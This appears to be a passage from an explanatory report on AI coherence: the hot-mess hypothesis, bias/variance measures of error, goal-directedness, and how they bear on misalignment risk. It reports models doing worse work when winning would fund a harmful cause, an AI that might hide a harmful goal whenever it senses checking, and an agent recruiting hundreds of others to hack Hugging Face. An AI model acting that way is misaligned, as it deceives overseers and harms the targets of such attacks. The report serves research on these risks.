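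Models did perform worse when the outcome was clearly harmful. When winning would fund a harmful cause, a model's entry won only 40.5% of comparisons with an entry written without any sponsor. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar case. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a bad cause if the estimate exceeded 40 million and to a good one otherwise. The model wrote that it should ignore the bet, then calculated 54 million, 52.6 million and 41 million before answering 36 million. This transcript alone could be ordinary indecision, but together with the sponsor experiment it suggests that broad judgements of good and bad can affect a model's work even if finer preferences do not.

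### The hot-mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he calls the hot mess theory of intelligence. He asked four scientists to list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the second group considered entities less coherent if the first group had considered them smarter.

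This was a small pilot study with raters who knew Sohl-Dickstein personally, and their rankings of coherence differed widely. The question may explain some of the disagreement. Raters had to judge how well an entity's behaviour fits a single utility function, how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far it avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on all three because it does only one simple thing. A company with many projects may do badly on the first even if its departments work well together. Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that people might wrongly judge a clever animal's behaviour incoherent because they don't understand its reasons.

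A less coherent AI is not necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An AI with ten times the capability of another is still five times as effective if it applies half as large a fraction coherently. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore argues that people should ask how much influence a system has on its environment. For example, ants may be more coherent than people, but people can still destroy an anthill when they build something.

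### Random and systematic errors

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to replace the raters' opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error.

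Suppose a model writes a program many times, and the program passes a test in 80% of attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.2 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the error incoherence is 0.16 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16) = 80%. If the program passes in only 20% of attempts, the squared bias is 0.64, the variance is still 0.16, and the error incoherence is 20%. With a single test like this, the measure equals the pass rate, so a model's incoherence score rises when it fails less often.

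The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random. When they repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers almost every time.

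One commenter on LessWrong thought this result was trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes do not automatically mean a larger random share, since a model that makes the same mistake every time has a large bias. Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Errors in longer attempts were much more random than errors in shorter ones, though accuracy was nearly the same. The extra reasoning may not have caused the randomness, since a model that becomes confused might both write more and answer less predictably.

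The results for size are mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained tiny models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a revised summary, they call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence inconsistent and the finding about long tasks their most robust one.

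*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post, argues that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model that almost never errs can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. One commenter added that playing games like rock-paper-scissors perfectly requires varying one's moves. A member of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

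Another reader defended the study's relevance by arguing that an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal should make the same kind of error repeatedly, so mostly random errors are evidence against such a goal. This argument is reasonable for errors that appear in the tests, but it is much weaker for an AI that hides its goal, because it would try to give the right answers whenever it thought someone was checking.

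Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. If a model's error on a question consists of 0.04 squared bias and 0.16 variance, averaging eight independent answers reduces the variance to 0.02 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.06. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers to science questions reduced the variance at about this rate. An agent often cannot average its actions this way, because it cannot take back an email or a payment and try again.

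### Which kind of coherence the risk argument needs

Language models can have increasingly consistent preferences and still make unpredictable errors on long tasks, because consistency and reliability are separate traits. An accountant may rank holidays in the same order every time someone asks, yet make different mistakes on each long audit. Even if she becomes reliable at audits, that doesn't mean a single goal explains everything she does.

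Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure the pursuit of a goal directly. Their score for a pattern of behaviour is the probability that an agent pursuing a randomly chosen goal would produce it, divided by the probability that an agent acting at random would. They also use a stricter version in which only a few situations bring any reward, so the agent has to plan ahead. This avoids the problem that any behaviour maximises some utility function, since few such goals would make endless twitching the best plan. They tested the method mainly in artificial worlds with ten states and on a small language model, so their work does not yet show how goal-directed current AI agents are.

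The version of the risk argument that avoids the word "utility" requires an AI to carry out a long plan and keep a harmful aim until the plan succeeds. The AI does not need to rank kayaks and horses consistently, or to have a single goal for its whole existence. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which one AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and they adopted it. An attack like this can do harm even if the agents drop the goal the next day.

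Consistent action over long tasks therefore matters most, and an AI's total error rate is a better guide to it than the share of its errors that are random. Suppose a plan has 300 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. With a 1% chance of such a mistake at each step, the plan succeeds about 5% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, it succeeds about 74% of the time, even if every mistake is random. Developers want this kind of reliability for ordinary work, so an AI's errors will provide less protection as it becomes more useful.

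A powerful AI with the reasoning models' near-neutral attitude to risk would be hard to buy off. But Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's stated preferences do not affect how well it works. If that is right, its choices between imaginary gambles are weak evidence of what it would do with real power.
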